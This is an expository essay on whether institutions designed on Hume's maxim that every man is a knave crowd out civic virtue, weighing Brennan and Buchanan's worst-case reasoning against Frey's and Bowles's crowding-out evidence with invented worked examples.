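# Whether institutions designed for knaves crowd out civic virtue

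## Hume's maxim and the charge against it

Anyone who designs a constitution, a tax code or the rules of an office must assume something about the people who will live under it, and political theorists have long disagreed about what to assume. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, the economist Samuel Bowles contrasts two of the oldest answers. Aristotle held that a good constitution forms good habits in its citizens. Machiavelli, in early sixteenth-century Florence, told founders of republics to assume that all men are wicked and to rely on laws to make them behave. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) gave Machiavelli's advice its best-known form when he recommended designing government as if every man were a knave. Economists later applied the idea to taxes, fines and contracts.

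Since the 1990s, the Swiss economist Bruno Frey, Bowles and others have charged that this advice can do harm its defenders did not account for. They argue that rules built on distrust can weaken the public spirit their designers hoped to do without, and so help produce the knaves those designers assumed.

### What Hume argued

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume credits the maxim to earlier "political writers". They held that whoever sets the checks of a constitution should suppose that every man is a knave who cares only for private interest, and should arrange them so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise people must depend on the goodwill of their rulers, which these writers considered no security at all.

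Hume calls the maxim just but admits that it is strange for a maxim to be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He thought that people behave worse in groups than alone, though he did not think them knaves. In private life, a sense of honour restrains most people because they care what others think of them. Inside a party, the same concern can encourage bad behaviour, because a member who does something shabby for the party's advantage can count on his colleagues' approval, and he soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints. Voting makes this worse because an assembly decides by majority. If private interest sways 51 members out of 100, the assembly acts as if the other 49 were not there.

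Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, restate the point about honour in economic terms. In an ordinary trade, the victim knows who cheated him, and the cheat bears the whole loss of reputation. In a party of n members, the disgrace falls on the party, so the cheat keeps his entire gain but bears only about 1/n of the disgrace. Hume's account is slightly different, because his party man has friends who applaud him, while Farrant and Paganelli's cheat benefits from being hard for outsiders to identify. Publishing how each member voted would make the cheat easier to identify, but it would do much less to stop his friends from applauding him.

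The essay was also a piece of party argument. Eugene Miller, who edited Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, notes that Hume was implicitly defending the minister Robert Walpole, who used Crown patronage to control the House of Commons. The Commons had the sole right to grant money and could have stripped the king of his remaining powers one by one. Hume argues that it refrained because the Crown had many offices to give away and individual members wanted them. Their private interest held back the collective ambition of the house.

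Farrant and Paganelli take this as proof that Hume relied exclusively on knavery to check knavery. That seems slightly too strong. Hume writes that the Crown's offices do their work "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". Even his own example of a constitution that runs on private interest needs some members to support the old constitution without a reward. If the arrangement alienated those members, it would lose some of its support.

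Later users of the maxim mostly dropped this detail. Alexander Hamilton took the phrase directly from Hume. In the twentieth century it became a motto of public choice theory, which assumes that politicians are self-interested, as economists assume of buyers and sellers. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, doubts that the sentence represents Hume's views, and says that public choice scholars quote it because it puts their own position elegantly. Erik Matson, in The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, contrasts Hume's reason for the maxim with the one that Brennan and James Buchanan gave, which was that even a few knavish acts in high office can do great damage. Matson prefers Hume's reason, which on this reading is that the danger comes from ordinary decent people who act together and feel righteous about it.

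### The terms of the dispute

A *knave* is a person who acts only on private interest and breaks a rule whenever doing so benefits him. He need not be stupid or reckless. Pigden's *A 'Sensible Knave'?* describes a figure Hume worried about elsewhere, an intelligent and selfish agent who feels no aversion to villainy, so injustice can be a rational strategy for him. The opposite of a knave is a *willing person*, who would behave well without any constraint. *Civic virtue* is the willingness of such a person to serve the common good, or to follow fair rules, without being paid or forced.

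A *constraint* is any check, fine, audit, veto or minimum requirement meant to stop knavish conduct. The *knave principle* is the advice to design institutions as if everyone subject to them were a knave. *Crowding out* occurs when an incentive or constraint makes people less willing to behave well, and *crowding in* occurs when it makes them more willing.

Bowles cites an estimate by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, drawn from a wide range of laboratory games, that 40 to 66 percent of subjects return favours even when doing so costs them money, while 20 to 30 percent act on self-interest in the way textbooks assume. Many people in the larger group cooperate only if others do and stop if others take advantage of them, so real people do not divide neatly into knaves and willing persons.

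### Why the maxim looks free of cost

Farrant and Paganelli set out the standard argument for planning around the worst case. If people are knaves, rules written for knaves leave nobody worse off. If people turn out to be angels, those rules either have no effect or reduce efficiency somewhat. But rules written for angels lead to large losses if people turn out to be knaves, so it seems better to write rules for knaves and risk the smaller loss.

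The comparison works only if people stay the same under either set of rules. Economists usually assume that they do. Bowles calls this assumption *separability*, meaning that incentives and moral motives add up and neither changes the other. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) points out that one can assume separability and still believe that people have plenty of moral motives. Hume and Jeremy Bentham knew that such motives exist, but on Bowles's account they and most later economists missed the possibility that a policy aimed at self-interest might disturb those motives.

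Bowles splits the effect of an incentive into two parts. The direct effect, ΔD, is what the incentive does by changing costs and benefits. The indirect effect, ΔI, is what it does by changing how much people care about doing the right thing. The total is

ΔT = ΔD + ΔI.

Under separability ΔI is zero and the total effect equals the direct effect. Suppose a town introduces a fine for dumping rubbish that would raise proper disposal by 10 units through its effect on costs alone (the figures are invented). If the fine also makes residents care less, and this lowers disposal by 4 units, disposal still rises by 6, so the fine works but crowds out some civic virtue. If the loss of care lowers disposal by 13 units, disposal falls by 3 and the town would have done better with no fine, which Bowles calls strong crowding out. If the fine instead reminds residents that dumping hurts their neighbours,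 and this adds 2 units, disposal rises by 12, which is crowding in.

A simple comparison of conduct before and after a fine will therefore miss the milder cases. Officials in the town that gained 6 units would probably consider the fine a success. To detect the missing 4, a researcher must estimate what purely self-interested people would have done under the same fine, which is far easier in a laboratory game than in a town.

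Bowles illustrates separability with a study of army cadets by Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues. They used questionnaires from nine entering classes at West Point, the United States military academy, to measure cadets' instrumental reasons for attending, such as getting a better job later, and their intrinsic reasons, such as wanting to be an army officer. The researchers followed 11,320 cadets for a decade after graduation. Stronger instrumental motives went with a higher chance of becoming a commissioned officer among cadets with weak intrinsic motives, but with a lower chance among those with middling or strong intrinsic motives. If the two kinds of motive had been separable, stronger instrumental motives would have gone with the same increase in that chance in every group.

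This is evidence about how motives combine, but weaker evidence about how rules affect people, because nobody assigned the cadets their motives or imposed a constraint on them. Cadets who arrived with both kinds of motive may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Three claims that run together

Arguments about the maxim tend to shift between the factual claim that people are knaves, the advice to design institutions as if they were, and the causal claim that institutions designed that way change people.

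Hume rejected the factual claim that everyone is a knave but accepted the advice to design institutions as if everyone were. So a critic who shows that most people are fairly decent has not answered him, although critics often write as if they had. The causal claim, that such institutions crowd out civic virtue, is a more serious problem for the advice, because if it is true, the precaution causes some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) distinguish these three points in *Trusting Constitutions*. They list two usual reasons for strict rules: people are knaves unless something restrains them, and bad conduct does disproportionate harm, so a designer should plan for the worst case rather than the average one. They add that both reasons omit the tendency of a constitution for knaves to crowd out civic virtue, which leads people to observe the constitution less.

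Hume's maxim can be good advice even if institutions designed for knaves crowd out some civic virtue. An audit might offend some honest clerks and still be justified by the theft it prevents.

The claim that rules change people is also ambiguous. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, distinguish two possible effects of an incentive. It might alter the situation, so that people who have several motives act on the more selfish ones while the incentive is in place. Or it might alter how people acquire their motives, so that they become more selfish and stay that way. Only the lasting change produces knaves in the full sense. If the change is temporary, a designer who regrets a rule can repeal it and get the old conduct back.

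### Citizens and officeholders

Hume wrote about checks on rulers, whose goodwill he refused to rely on, and his examples are a king, a house of lords and a house of commons. Others have since applied his advice to everyone else. Bowles's 2008 article presents it as advice about "constitutions and public policies", and much of the research on crowding out concerns parents, taxpayers, workers and students.

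Hume's reasoning does not by itself extend to individual taxpayers. He thought people were more honest in their private than in their public capacity, and a taxpayer filling in a return alone has no party to approve of his dishonesty and no majority to outvote him if he is honest. There may be good reasons to treat him as a potential knave, but they are not in Hume's essay.

The same gap weakens the critics' case. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, Frey wants rules that are strict enough to deter exploitation but still convey trust to citizens and politicians. Yet the main evidence on civic virtue in *Trusting Constitutions* comes from tax compliance in Swiss cantons. Evidence that distrust makes taxpayers less honest does not show that audits have the same effect on ministers, who are few, have sought the job, and can each do a great deal of damage.

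### A simple test

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides have to disagree about. Let w be the share of willing people among those who act under a constraint, so that 1 − w is the share of knaves. Let G be the good conduct gained per knave when the constraint comes in, and L the good conduct lost per willing person. The constraint raises total good conduct only if

(1 − w)G > wL.

If w = 0.6, G = 5 and L = 4, a group of 100 has 40 knaves and 60 willing people. Under the constraint, each knave adds 5 units of good conduct, for a total of 200, and each willing person withdraws 4, for a total of 240. Averaged over the whole group, the gain is 2.0 per person and the loss is 2.4, so the group is worse off even though every knave behaves better.

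With the same G and L, the answer depends on who is in the group:

| Share willing (w) | Gained per head | Lost per head | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | −2.2 |

The break-even share is G/(G + L), here 5/9, or about 56 percent. Under separability, L is zero for people who already behave as well as they can, so any constraint that improves any knave at all passes the test, and the maxim appears to have no downside. If the constraint crowds in civic virtue, L is negative and the constraint improves the behavior of knaves and others alike.

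L is a net figure. A willing person who had room to improve may do slightly better under a fine, but improve less than the fine alone should have made her. That is crowding out on Bowles's definition, but it is not a loss under the test. So an experiment that finds crowding out does not by itself show that the constraint did harm.

The strength of the constraint matters too. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish *marginal* crowding out, which depends on the size of the incentive, from *categorical* crowding out, which any incentive causes, whatever its size. If the loss is categorical and L is 4 however mild the constraint, then with w at 0.6, G must exceed 6 for the constraint to do more good than harm. A token fine would be the worst choice, because it would offend as much as a large fine but deter hardly anyone.

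The test has limits, some of which favour Hume. It adds up conduct person by person, which suits taxpaying or littering but not an assembly that votes by majority, where the good conduct of a minority may not affect the result. The test also needs care where one knave can do enormous damage. If the 40 knaves could each loot a treasury, a realistic G might be 50 instead of 5, and the gain of 20 per head would far exceed a loss of 2.4.

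Another limit of the test favours the critics. It takes w as given, while the causal claim in its lasting form is that the constraint lowers w. If a legislature adopts the constraint when w = 0.6, where it fails the test, and some years of living under it lower w to 0.5, the constraint then passes, with 2.5 gained against 2.0 lost. An official who ran the test then would conclude that the legislature had been right to adopt it.

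## The case for designing as if everyone were a knave

Comparing (1 − w)G with wL treats a unit of good conduct as equally valuable whoever supplies it. Defenders of the knave principle reject this for constitutions because they think a bad ruler does more harm than a good ruler does good. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the most careful modern case for this view. Their earlier books on taxes and money had assumed that governments exploit whatever powers they hold, and one reviewer found "fascist" overtones in such cynicism. Brennan and Buchanan (1985) replied in *The Reason of Rules*, where they describe two ways out of social conflict. People might become morally better, or they might stay as they are and live under rules that limit what each can do to the others. Brennan and Buchanan don't call moral improvement an unworthy project, but they consider its record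 dubious and concentrate on the rules.

### A contract with a stranger

The book's fourth chapter, *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, compares a constitution to a building contract. A client who must pay a builder a large sum in advance asks about reputations first, and would not hire anyone she thought likely to cheat. But her lawyer drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there to cover that case. She may want it written that way even if she is confident that her builder is honest.

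A founder has more reason for caution than the client, because he cannot ask about the reputation of people who will hold office in fifty years. In New York's debates over the United States Constitution, Melancton Smith argued that Congress would eventually become corrupt, so it was wise to add more checks than present conditions required. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule quotes Smith in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* as an example of a way of thinking that Vermeule traces to Hume's maxim.

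This argument doesn't require a low opinion of people in general. Brennan and Buchanan call the self-interested individual a "useful fiction", and they admit that self-interest doesn't easily explain why people vote in large elections or pay income tax voluntarily. In a 1981 paper they had already argued that predicting behaviour under existing rules and choosing among rules might require different assumptions about human motives.

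They also concede that the comparison does not show that the contract is worth having, which depends on its cost. They count the cost of drafting it but do not consider that a builder might do worse work after reading forty pages of terms written out of distrust.

### Why the worst case gets extra weight

A founder might try to be fair by planning for the average officeholder. Brennan and Buchanan use monopolies to explain why this would be a mistake. Suppose half of all monopolists restrict output to maximise profit, while the other half, out of public spirit, sell as much as a competitive market would. The average monopolist is halfway between them. But the harm, meaning the value of the trades that restricted output prevents, grows with the square of the shortfall:

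W = ½s(q_c − q)²

Here q is the monopolist's output, q_c is the competitive output and s is the steepness of the demand curve.

As an invented example, let s = 1 and q_c = 100, and let an exploiter sell 50. Each exploiter does harm of ½ × 50² = 1,250, and each public-spirited monopolist does none. With equal numbers of each, the average harm is 625. An analyst who looked only at the average monopolist, with sales of 75, would calculate ½ × 25² = 312.5 and miss half the harm. The harm curve is *convex*, meaning that each further step away from good conduct does more damage than the one before. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that even a founder who is not risk-averse should choose rules as though he were.

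Convexity is a good argument for pessimism, but it does not by itself justify supposing every man a knave. In the same example, a founder who took every monopolist for an exploiter would expect harm of 1,250, twice the correct figure. He would get the right figure by assuming that every monopolist sells about 65 units, which is 71 percent of the way from public spirit to full exploitation. If only one monopolist in ten were an exploiter, the right assumption would be 32 percent of the way. Brennan and Buchanan say only that the right model is more cynical than the observed average, and that something reasonably close to the pure exploiter may be justified.

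Convexity can still change the verdict on a constraint. With w = 0.6, G = 5 and L = 4, the constraint failed, by 2.0 to 2.4. Now count each unit of knavish harm twice, on the ground that it comes from the steep part of the curve. The gain becomes 4.0 against an unchanged loss of 2.4. The constraint passes, even though it costs exactly as much civic virtue as before. If h is the weight on knavish harm, the test becomes

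h(1 − w)G > wL.

| Share willing (w) | Gain per head, counted twice | Loss per head | Net | Weight h needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.2 | +5.8 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | +1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 3.2 |

At w = 0.6, any weight above 1.2 is enough to justify the constraint. Where four people in five are willing (w = 0.8), doubling the weight is not enough, and a defender has to show that knavish harm is more than three times as bad, unit for unit. That is easy to believe of a treasurer or a general, but harder to believe of people who drop litter, since the tenth piece on the pavement is probably no worse than the first.

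The loss L also has to stay small, though in the doubled example it could rise from 4 to about 6.7 before the constraint failed again. But the extra weight applies to the worst conduct, whoever is responsible for it. If a constraint makes willing people slightly less conscientious, their lapses can fairly be counted once. If it embitters them until they behave like knaves, their lapses belong on the steep part of the curve too, and the comparison becomes a gain of 4.0 against a loss of 4.8. So if the critics are right that distrust produces knaves, convexity strengthens their case as well.

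Brennan and Buchanan exclude L by a rule of method instead of estimating it. They argue that an economist comparing two institutions must assume the same kind of person in both, or he cannot tell whether different results come from the institutions or from his assumptions. They then set aside changes in preferences that institutions cause, on the grounds that economists cannot explain them, and place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to bring them back in. This is defensible as a way to keep an analysis tidy, but it gives no reason to believe that L is zero.

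Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, objects that institutions plausibly affect motives by attracting different people, as monastic orders with different vows do, and perhaps also by changing the people who join. If one constitution works better for selfish officials and another for public-spirited ones, the choice between them depends on which kind of officials the country will have, and a preference for uniform assumptions cannot settle that.

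Kornhauser also notes that the knave is not the worst case, since a ruler who enjoyed hurting people would do more damage than one who only wanted their money. A founder who plans for knaves and ignores sadists has therefore judged sadists too rare to worry about, and he can presumably make the same kind of judgment about knaves. Brennan later moved towards Kornhauser's position in a book with Alan Hamlin.

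Brennan and Buchanan have a good answer to anyone who cites the decent officials of an existing state as counterevidence. Those officials work under laws, elections and audits, so their record does not show how they would behave without these constraints. It also does not show how they would behave if they were trusted more.

### Who takes office, and what the others do

The mix of people who reach office may differ from the mix in the population. Brennan and Buchanan point out that if a government auctioned a monopoly, the person who meant to exploit it most fully would be among the highest bidders. They expect political office, similarly, to go to those who value power most. In the example, if w is 0.6 among citizens but 0.5 among those who reach office, the constraint passes without any doubling.

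Brennan and Buchanan present this as a presumption and offer no data on who runs for office. Their comparison with an auction also leaves out the voters, who can reject a candidate for wanting the job too much. And the people they have in mind are not all knaves, since they include anyone with passionate projects that require power over others, "be these moral or otherwise". A zealot is dangerous too, but rules that appeal to private interest will do little to stop him if he would gladly pay a fine for his cause.

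Their remaining argument goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that the righteous must act with suspicion even when they outnumber the wicked, because nobody can tell the two apart. Brennan and Buchanan compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. They imagine a game in which two people each choose to cooperate or cheat. Cheating gains a player $1 if the other cooperates, and saves her $20 if the other cheats. They then make the players mildly altruistic, so that each values a dollar for the other as much as ten cents for herself.

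One set of payoffs that fits this description gives each player $10 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains $11 and the cooperator loses $20. Suppose an altruistic player adds a tenth of the other player's payoff to her own. Against a cooperator, she values cooperating at 10 + 1 = 11 and cheating at 11 − 2 = 9, so she prefers to cooperate. Against a cheat, she values cooperating at −20 + 1.10 = −18.90 and cheating at zero. She will therefore cooperate only if she expects about 90 percent of the people she meets to cooperate. Fehr and Gächter put the share of people who return favours at 66 percent at most. In such a population, with these payoffs, everybody would cheat, although most would have preferred not to.

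A constraint that stopped the worst cheats could let the others act on their better motives, so L would be negative. This is why Brennan and Buchanan call public-spirited motives "delicate flowers", which do best where social order does not depend on them. This is the most attractive part of their case, because it values virtue and tries to protect it. But they overlook what people might infer from a rule. If people conclude from a harsh new rule that cheats must be common, some who used to cooperate will stop. With a threshold as high as 90 percent, even a little bad news can greatly reduce cooperation.

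### Madison's precautions

James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution and defended it in the *Federalist* papers, wrote in *Federalist* 57 that a constitution should first aim to obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while in office. He relied mainly on elections to do this. In *Federalist* 51 he called the separation of powers and the checks between branches "auxiliary precautions", for use where elections were not enough. He argued that officials' personal ambition should be tied to the powers of their offices, so that they would resist when another branch encroached on those powers.

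Law & Liberty's *Political Institutions Can't Foster Virtue, They Can Only Channel Vice* places Madison among the pessimists. On this reading, he and the other framers left virtue to families, schools and congregations, and expected institutions only to contain vice. This fits *Federalist* 51 well but fits *Federalist* 57 less well, because there Madison wants to find virtuous rulers first and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He also assumes that these precautions will not damage the rulers' virtue.

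### Hume and the second best

Vermeule reads Hume's maxim as a precaution and distinguishes two ways to justify it. If founders have some idea how many officeholders will be knaves, they can give extra weight to the disproportionate harm that knaves do, as Brennan and Buchanan recommend. If founders have no idea, they might use the *maximin* rule and choose the constitution whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't take the proportion of knaves into account, so founders using it would choose the same constitution for a nation of saints as for a nation of thieves.

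Vermeule also calls Hume a second-best thinker in the title of his 2003 article, *Hume's Second-Best Constitutionalism*. The term comes from economics. When one part of an ideal arrangement is out of reach, getting closer to the rest of it can make things worse, because some of the flaws may have been offsetting others. Vermeule (2006), in *Second-Best Democracy*, gives the example of feudal lords. Having none would be best, but if that is impossible, many rival lords are better than one.

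Farrant and Paganelli interpret Hume as arguing that nobody can abolish knavery, and that a reformer who removes some of it may remove whatever was holding the rest in check. They quote his remark, from another essay, that a magistrate often "can only cure one vice by another". The Crown's patronage was a cure of this kind because it restrained the House of Commons.

On this reading, Hume does not always support adding constraints. A ban on patronage would constrain knaves and be popular, but Hume's own example implies that it could have upset the balance he admired. A founder working under second-best conditions has to ask what each vice currently restrains before he forbids it.

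### When a safeguard creates another danger

The Antifederalists, who opposed the new American constitution, wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because a ruler might use an army to seize power. Hamilton replied that a country without an army invites invasion, and that a foreign conqueror would destroy liberty as surely as a domestic tyrant. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, uses this dispute to show that precautions carry risks of their own, sometimes the same risk they were meant to reduce. Maximin is little help, since either choice could end in catastrophe. The framers rejected the ban and limited military appropriations to two years at a time. Standing armies did not become a regular feature of the federal government until after the Civil War, so the ban appears at least to have been unnecessary.

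Paralysis is the more general danger. Suppose founders who fear a dictator give a legislature, a president and a court the power to block one another. In quiet times this may work well. In a crisis it may prevent reforms that most people want, until the public accepts a strongman who promises to remove the obstacles. Hamilton warned the Philadelphia convention about this when he remarked that "Rome was obliged to create dictators". In Vermeule's summary, given in Legal History Blog's *Vermeule on the Publius Paradox* (2018), people throw off constitutional bonds altogether if the bonds are too tight.

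The evidence for this sequence is thin. It comes mostly from Latin America, where presidents elected separately from the legislature have often given way to dictators. But José Antonio Cheibub argues that countries that were already unstable were more likely to adopt presidential systems, which would produce the same pattern even if the checks did no harm. Term limits, a popular precaution against knaves, could increase the risk of a coup because a strong leader in his last term has little left to gain by obeying the rules. Vermeule cites research that suggests a roughly one-in-eight chance that they do, which most founders would accept.

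Brennan and Buchanan can accept much of this. They acknowledge that a rule such as a balanced-budget requirement might stop a far-sighted government from doing something useful, and that this counts against the rule. Their convexity argument applies to paralysis as readily as to theft. In the harm-weighted example, the constraint came out ahead by 1.6 units per head. It would lose that advantage if it also created a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crisis with a loss of more than 160 units per head. Vermeule wants founders to weigh all such risks together, with no standing preference for precaution. Turley (2015), who reviewed his book, was not persuaded that they should give up precautionary rules. Because the numbers are nearly always unknown in constitutional design, the two approaches differ in practice mainly over who has to prove the case.

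A harder problem for the knave principle is that the people who have the power to check others may be knaves too. Madison thought that a selfish minority could do little harm because the majority would outvote it. But when Vermeule wrote, the filibuster allowed 41 of the 100 senators to block a presidential appointment and leave the office vacant. Brennan and Buchanan's own reasoning implies that a veto, like any other power, should attract people who intend to exploit it.

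The same problem applies to enforcement. Buchanan asked the economist Richard Musgrave whether he would not want a muzzle on a pet tiger, and Musgrave answered that he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Farrant and Paganelli think the comparison makes constitutions look more reliable than they are. A muzzle works whatever the tiger's character, but a constitutional rule works only if somebody enforces it, often against his own interest, and a knave would not bother. They conclude that Buchanan implicitly relies on angels to write the rules and uphold them. Brennan and Buchanan come close to admitting this when they hope, late in their book, for a new "civic religion" that would teach citizens to be sceptical of politics and attached to constitutional limits. If the rules depend on such people, then L has to include any effect that living under rules for knaves has on the willingness of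 judges, auditors and voters to enforce them.

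## The case that distrustful rules produce knaves

Buchanan's rules need judges, auditors and voters who will enforce them even when doing so is against their own interests. In 1997 Frey argued that a constitution written on Buchanan's assumptions would make such people rarer. He thought that laws expressing general distrust risk destroying the goodwill that citizens and politicians have towards the state, though he did not propose to give up deterrence.

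### How goodwill is supposed to erode

Frey borrowed the mechanism from social psychologists who had found that people paid for something they enjoyed often lost interest in it. Frey and colleagues describe two processes behind this. In the first, someone compelled to do what she would have done anyway has more reasons than she needs, and because she can't drop the external reason, she drops her own. The second involves self-esteem. If a rule takes no account of her goodwill, she may conclude that nobody values it and stop offering it.

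On this theory, a rule crowds out civic virtue if people perceive it as controlling and crowds it in if they perceive it as supportive. For constitutions, Frey and colleagues consider two conditions especially important. People resent a rule less if they helped make it, and more if they deal closely with whoever enforces it. They add that the damage can spread, so a shopkeeper humiliated by a tax inspector might also stop voting or giving to charity. If so, a study of tax returns alone would miss part of the damage. Their evidence for this is that voter turnout, charitable giving and other forms of cooperation moved together in the United States, which could easily have some other cause.

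Frey and colleagues' example of a trusting law is a tax system in which citizens declare their own income and the tax authority bears the burden of proof if it doubts them. In a distrustful system, the state takes the tax out of gross pay and citizens must claim back any refund they can show they are owed. Frey and colleagues place Switzerland and the United States in the trusting group, and Germany, France and Italy in the distrustful group. The United States fits its group imperfectly, because American employers also withhold income tax from wages.

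The psychological evidence is also narrower than Frey's use of it. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) describes a dispute between rival reviews of the laboratory studies, one of which called the undermining effect of rewards "largely a myth". A later review by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan covered 97 experimental effects and found that tangible rewards reduced motivation by a moderately large amount when the task was interesting. They objected that the sceptics had included dull tasks, where people had no motivation to lose. But hardly anyone finds tax returns interesting, so people who fill them in honestly presumably do so out of duty. Frey needs separate evidence that duty responds to rewards and controls as enjoyment does.

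Not every inner motive is worth protecting, and it would be good for a constitution to crowd out a zealot's passion. Frey and Jegen mention greed, envy and vengeance, and report that soldiers who fight for external rewards are less likely to commit crimes and treat prisoners more humanely.

### Referendums in place of checks

Frey's remedy is to give citizens more direct power. Popular initiatives let them put their own proposals to a vote, and referendums let them reject laws that parliament has passed. On his theory, residents should keep more of their goodwill if they voted for a parking fine than if a distant ministry imposed it.

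For politicians, though, referendums and federalism are constraints. A referendum gives citizens a veto, and Frey and colleagues say it is valuable partly because it forces politicians to supply what citizens want. Frey and Bohnet, in *Democracy by Competition*, call the two institutions the key factors in keeping politics competitive, much as an economist might describe what stops firms from overcharging when they otherwise would.

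So Frey's proposal mostly shifts distrust from citizens to officeholders, by giving voters a check they can use against officeholders' laws. This is closer to Hume than the title of Frey's article suggests, since Hume's maxim was about rulers. It also leaves a gap in Frey's argument, because he says that distrust erodes the goodwill of politicians as well as citizens, and a minister whose laws the voters keep overturning might well feel controlled.

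His point about closeness is a partial reply. Voters are further from the minister than an auditor working inside the ministry would be, and they can reject a bill without accusing anybody of theft. Hume might still have worried about the voters, because they decide by majority and in secret, so none of them risks disgrace for a selfish vote.

### Four ways a rule can change motives

Bowles's theory is more general, because it covers taxes, fines, bonuses and controls of every kind and does not depend on people enjoying what they do. In his 2008 article he reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly failed. Incentives strengthened moral motives in a few of the experiments but weakened them in most. He gives four explanations, which an invented town can illustrate. Its residents have always cleared snow from the pavement outside their homes, and the council now introduces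 a $20 charge for anyone who does not.

The first is *framing*. People look for cues about what kind of situation they are in, and a price suggests a market. A man who used to ask himself what he owed his neighbours now asks whether an extra hour in bed is worth $20. Bowles thinks something like this happened in Haifa, where parents were late to collect their children more often after day-care centres began fining them for it.

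A rule may also affect how people acquire their preferences, which Bowles calls *endogenous preferences*. Children in the town see their neighbours shovelling and assume the charge is the reason. Civic virtue then looks rarer than it is, and since people tend to copy what seems common, fewer of the children grow up with it. If the council later abolishes the charge, these children won't go back to the old habit because they never had it.

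The third explanation is loss of *self-determination*. One woman used to clear the whole street because she liked being useful. Then the council sent her a timetable, with a start at seven and a form to sign. She still clears her own stretch on time, but she leaves the rest because she no longer feels that the work is hers. This can happen without any money being involved, and even if she doesn't think badly of the council.

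The last is the *information* about the rule-maker that people take from a rule. Suppose the council puts cameras on only one street. The residents there may reasonably conclude that the council thinks they are shirkers, and some will see no reason to keep making an effort for people who think that of them.

Bowles sees a common cause behind several of these. People act partly to get things and partly to be good, or to be known as good. A charge makes it harder for the man with the shovel to show his neighbours, or himself, that he is working for their sake.

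In practice the explanations overlap, and a real charge could work through all of them at once. In their larger review of fifty experiments, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes judged that framing might explain the results in 49 percent of studies, information in 29 percent, self-determination in about a quarter and lasting changes in learning in 18 percent. These figures total more than 100 percent because many studies fitted more than one explanation, and few experimenters had set out to tell the explanations apart. Crowding in appeared in 31 percent of studies. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also warn that nearly all these experiments concern sharing or cooperation, where people have social motives to lose, so the percentages do not show how common crowding out is in the wider economy.

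A law can weaken civic cooperation without changing anyone's motives. Bowles (2005), in *Social Preferences and Public Policy*, gives an example from the Himalayan district of Kumaon, where village councils had long controlled access to their own forests. The British colonial administration took over the forests during the First World War, but after violent protests it backed down and opened the less valuable ones to every genuine resident of the district. In 1932 the villagers of Papdev stopped a neighbour, Jeet Lal, from cutting grass in a reserve because he had not helped to build its fence. He took them to court, where they were fined, and they lost on appeal because the new rules gave him an unconditional right of access. The villagers were still willing to enforce their norm, but they could now be fined for doing so. The case shows how law can disable civic virtue, but it is weak evidence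 about distrust itself because the colonial rules weren't written with knaves in mind.

Bowles's contrasting case is the lobster fishermen of Maine. Groups from each harbour guard their own territory and cut the traps of intruders. The state recognises these territories and steps in when conflicts get out of hand, and it needs only six officers for 6,800 fishermen. Here the constraint and the local norm support each other. According to Kranton's (2021) review of *The Moral Economy*, Bowles expresses a more general hope in the book's concluding chapters that policy makers who attend to how incentives and social norms interact can make them complements. He therefore wants to extend Hume's maxim so that a good constitution both harnesses selfish motives and cultivates public-spirited ones.

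### Weakened incentives and reversed ones

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes split the indirect effect in Bowles's formula into a categorical part and a marginal part. In simpler notation than theirs, an incentive of size s changes a person's motivation to contribute by

ΔT = s + V(c + ms).

The first term, s, is the direct effect. V is the strength of the values that would move her without an incentive. The categorical part, c, is the proportional change in those values as soon as any incentive appears, and the marginal part, m, is the further proportional change for each unit of the incentive. Both are negative when values are crowded out and positive when they are crowded in. If both are zero, separability holds.

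Suppose V = 10 and values can fall to zero but no lower. The table shows the total effect in four invented cases.

| Size of incentive (s) | Separability | Lost through mere presence (c = −0.4) | Lost with size, mild (m = −0.05) | Lost with size, severe (m = −0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +5 | +1 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | +10 | +6 | +5 | 0 |
| 15 | +15 | +11 | +7.5 | +5 |

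In the mild case, the incentive works at every size, but only half as well as it should. In the severe case, a moderate increase makes conduct worse. Once people have no values left to lose, the incentive starts to work again, a pattern that Frey and Jegen also describe. A founder who looked only at conduct would be pleased with the +5 in the bottom right corner. But by then everyone is acting purely on the incentive, so they will behave like the knaves he planned for wherever inspectors cannot reach.

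The formula also implies that crowding out is largest where V is largest, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments with this result. Because a pure knave has no values to lose, a distrustful rule mainly worsens the conduct of the people who least needed it.

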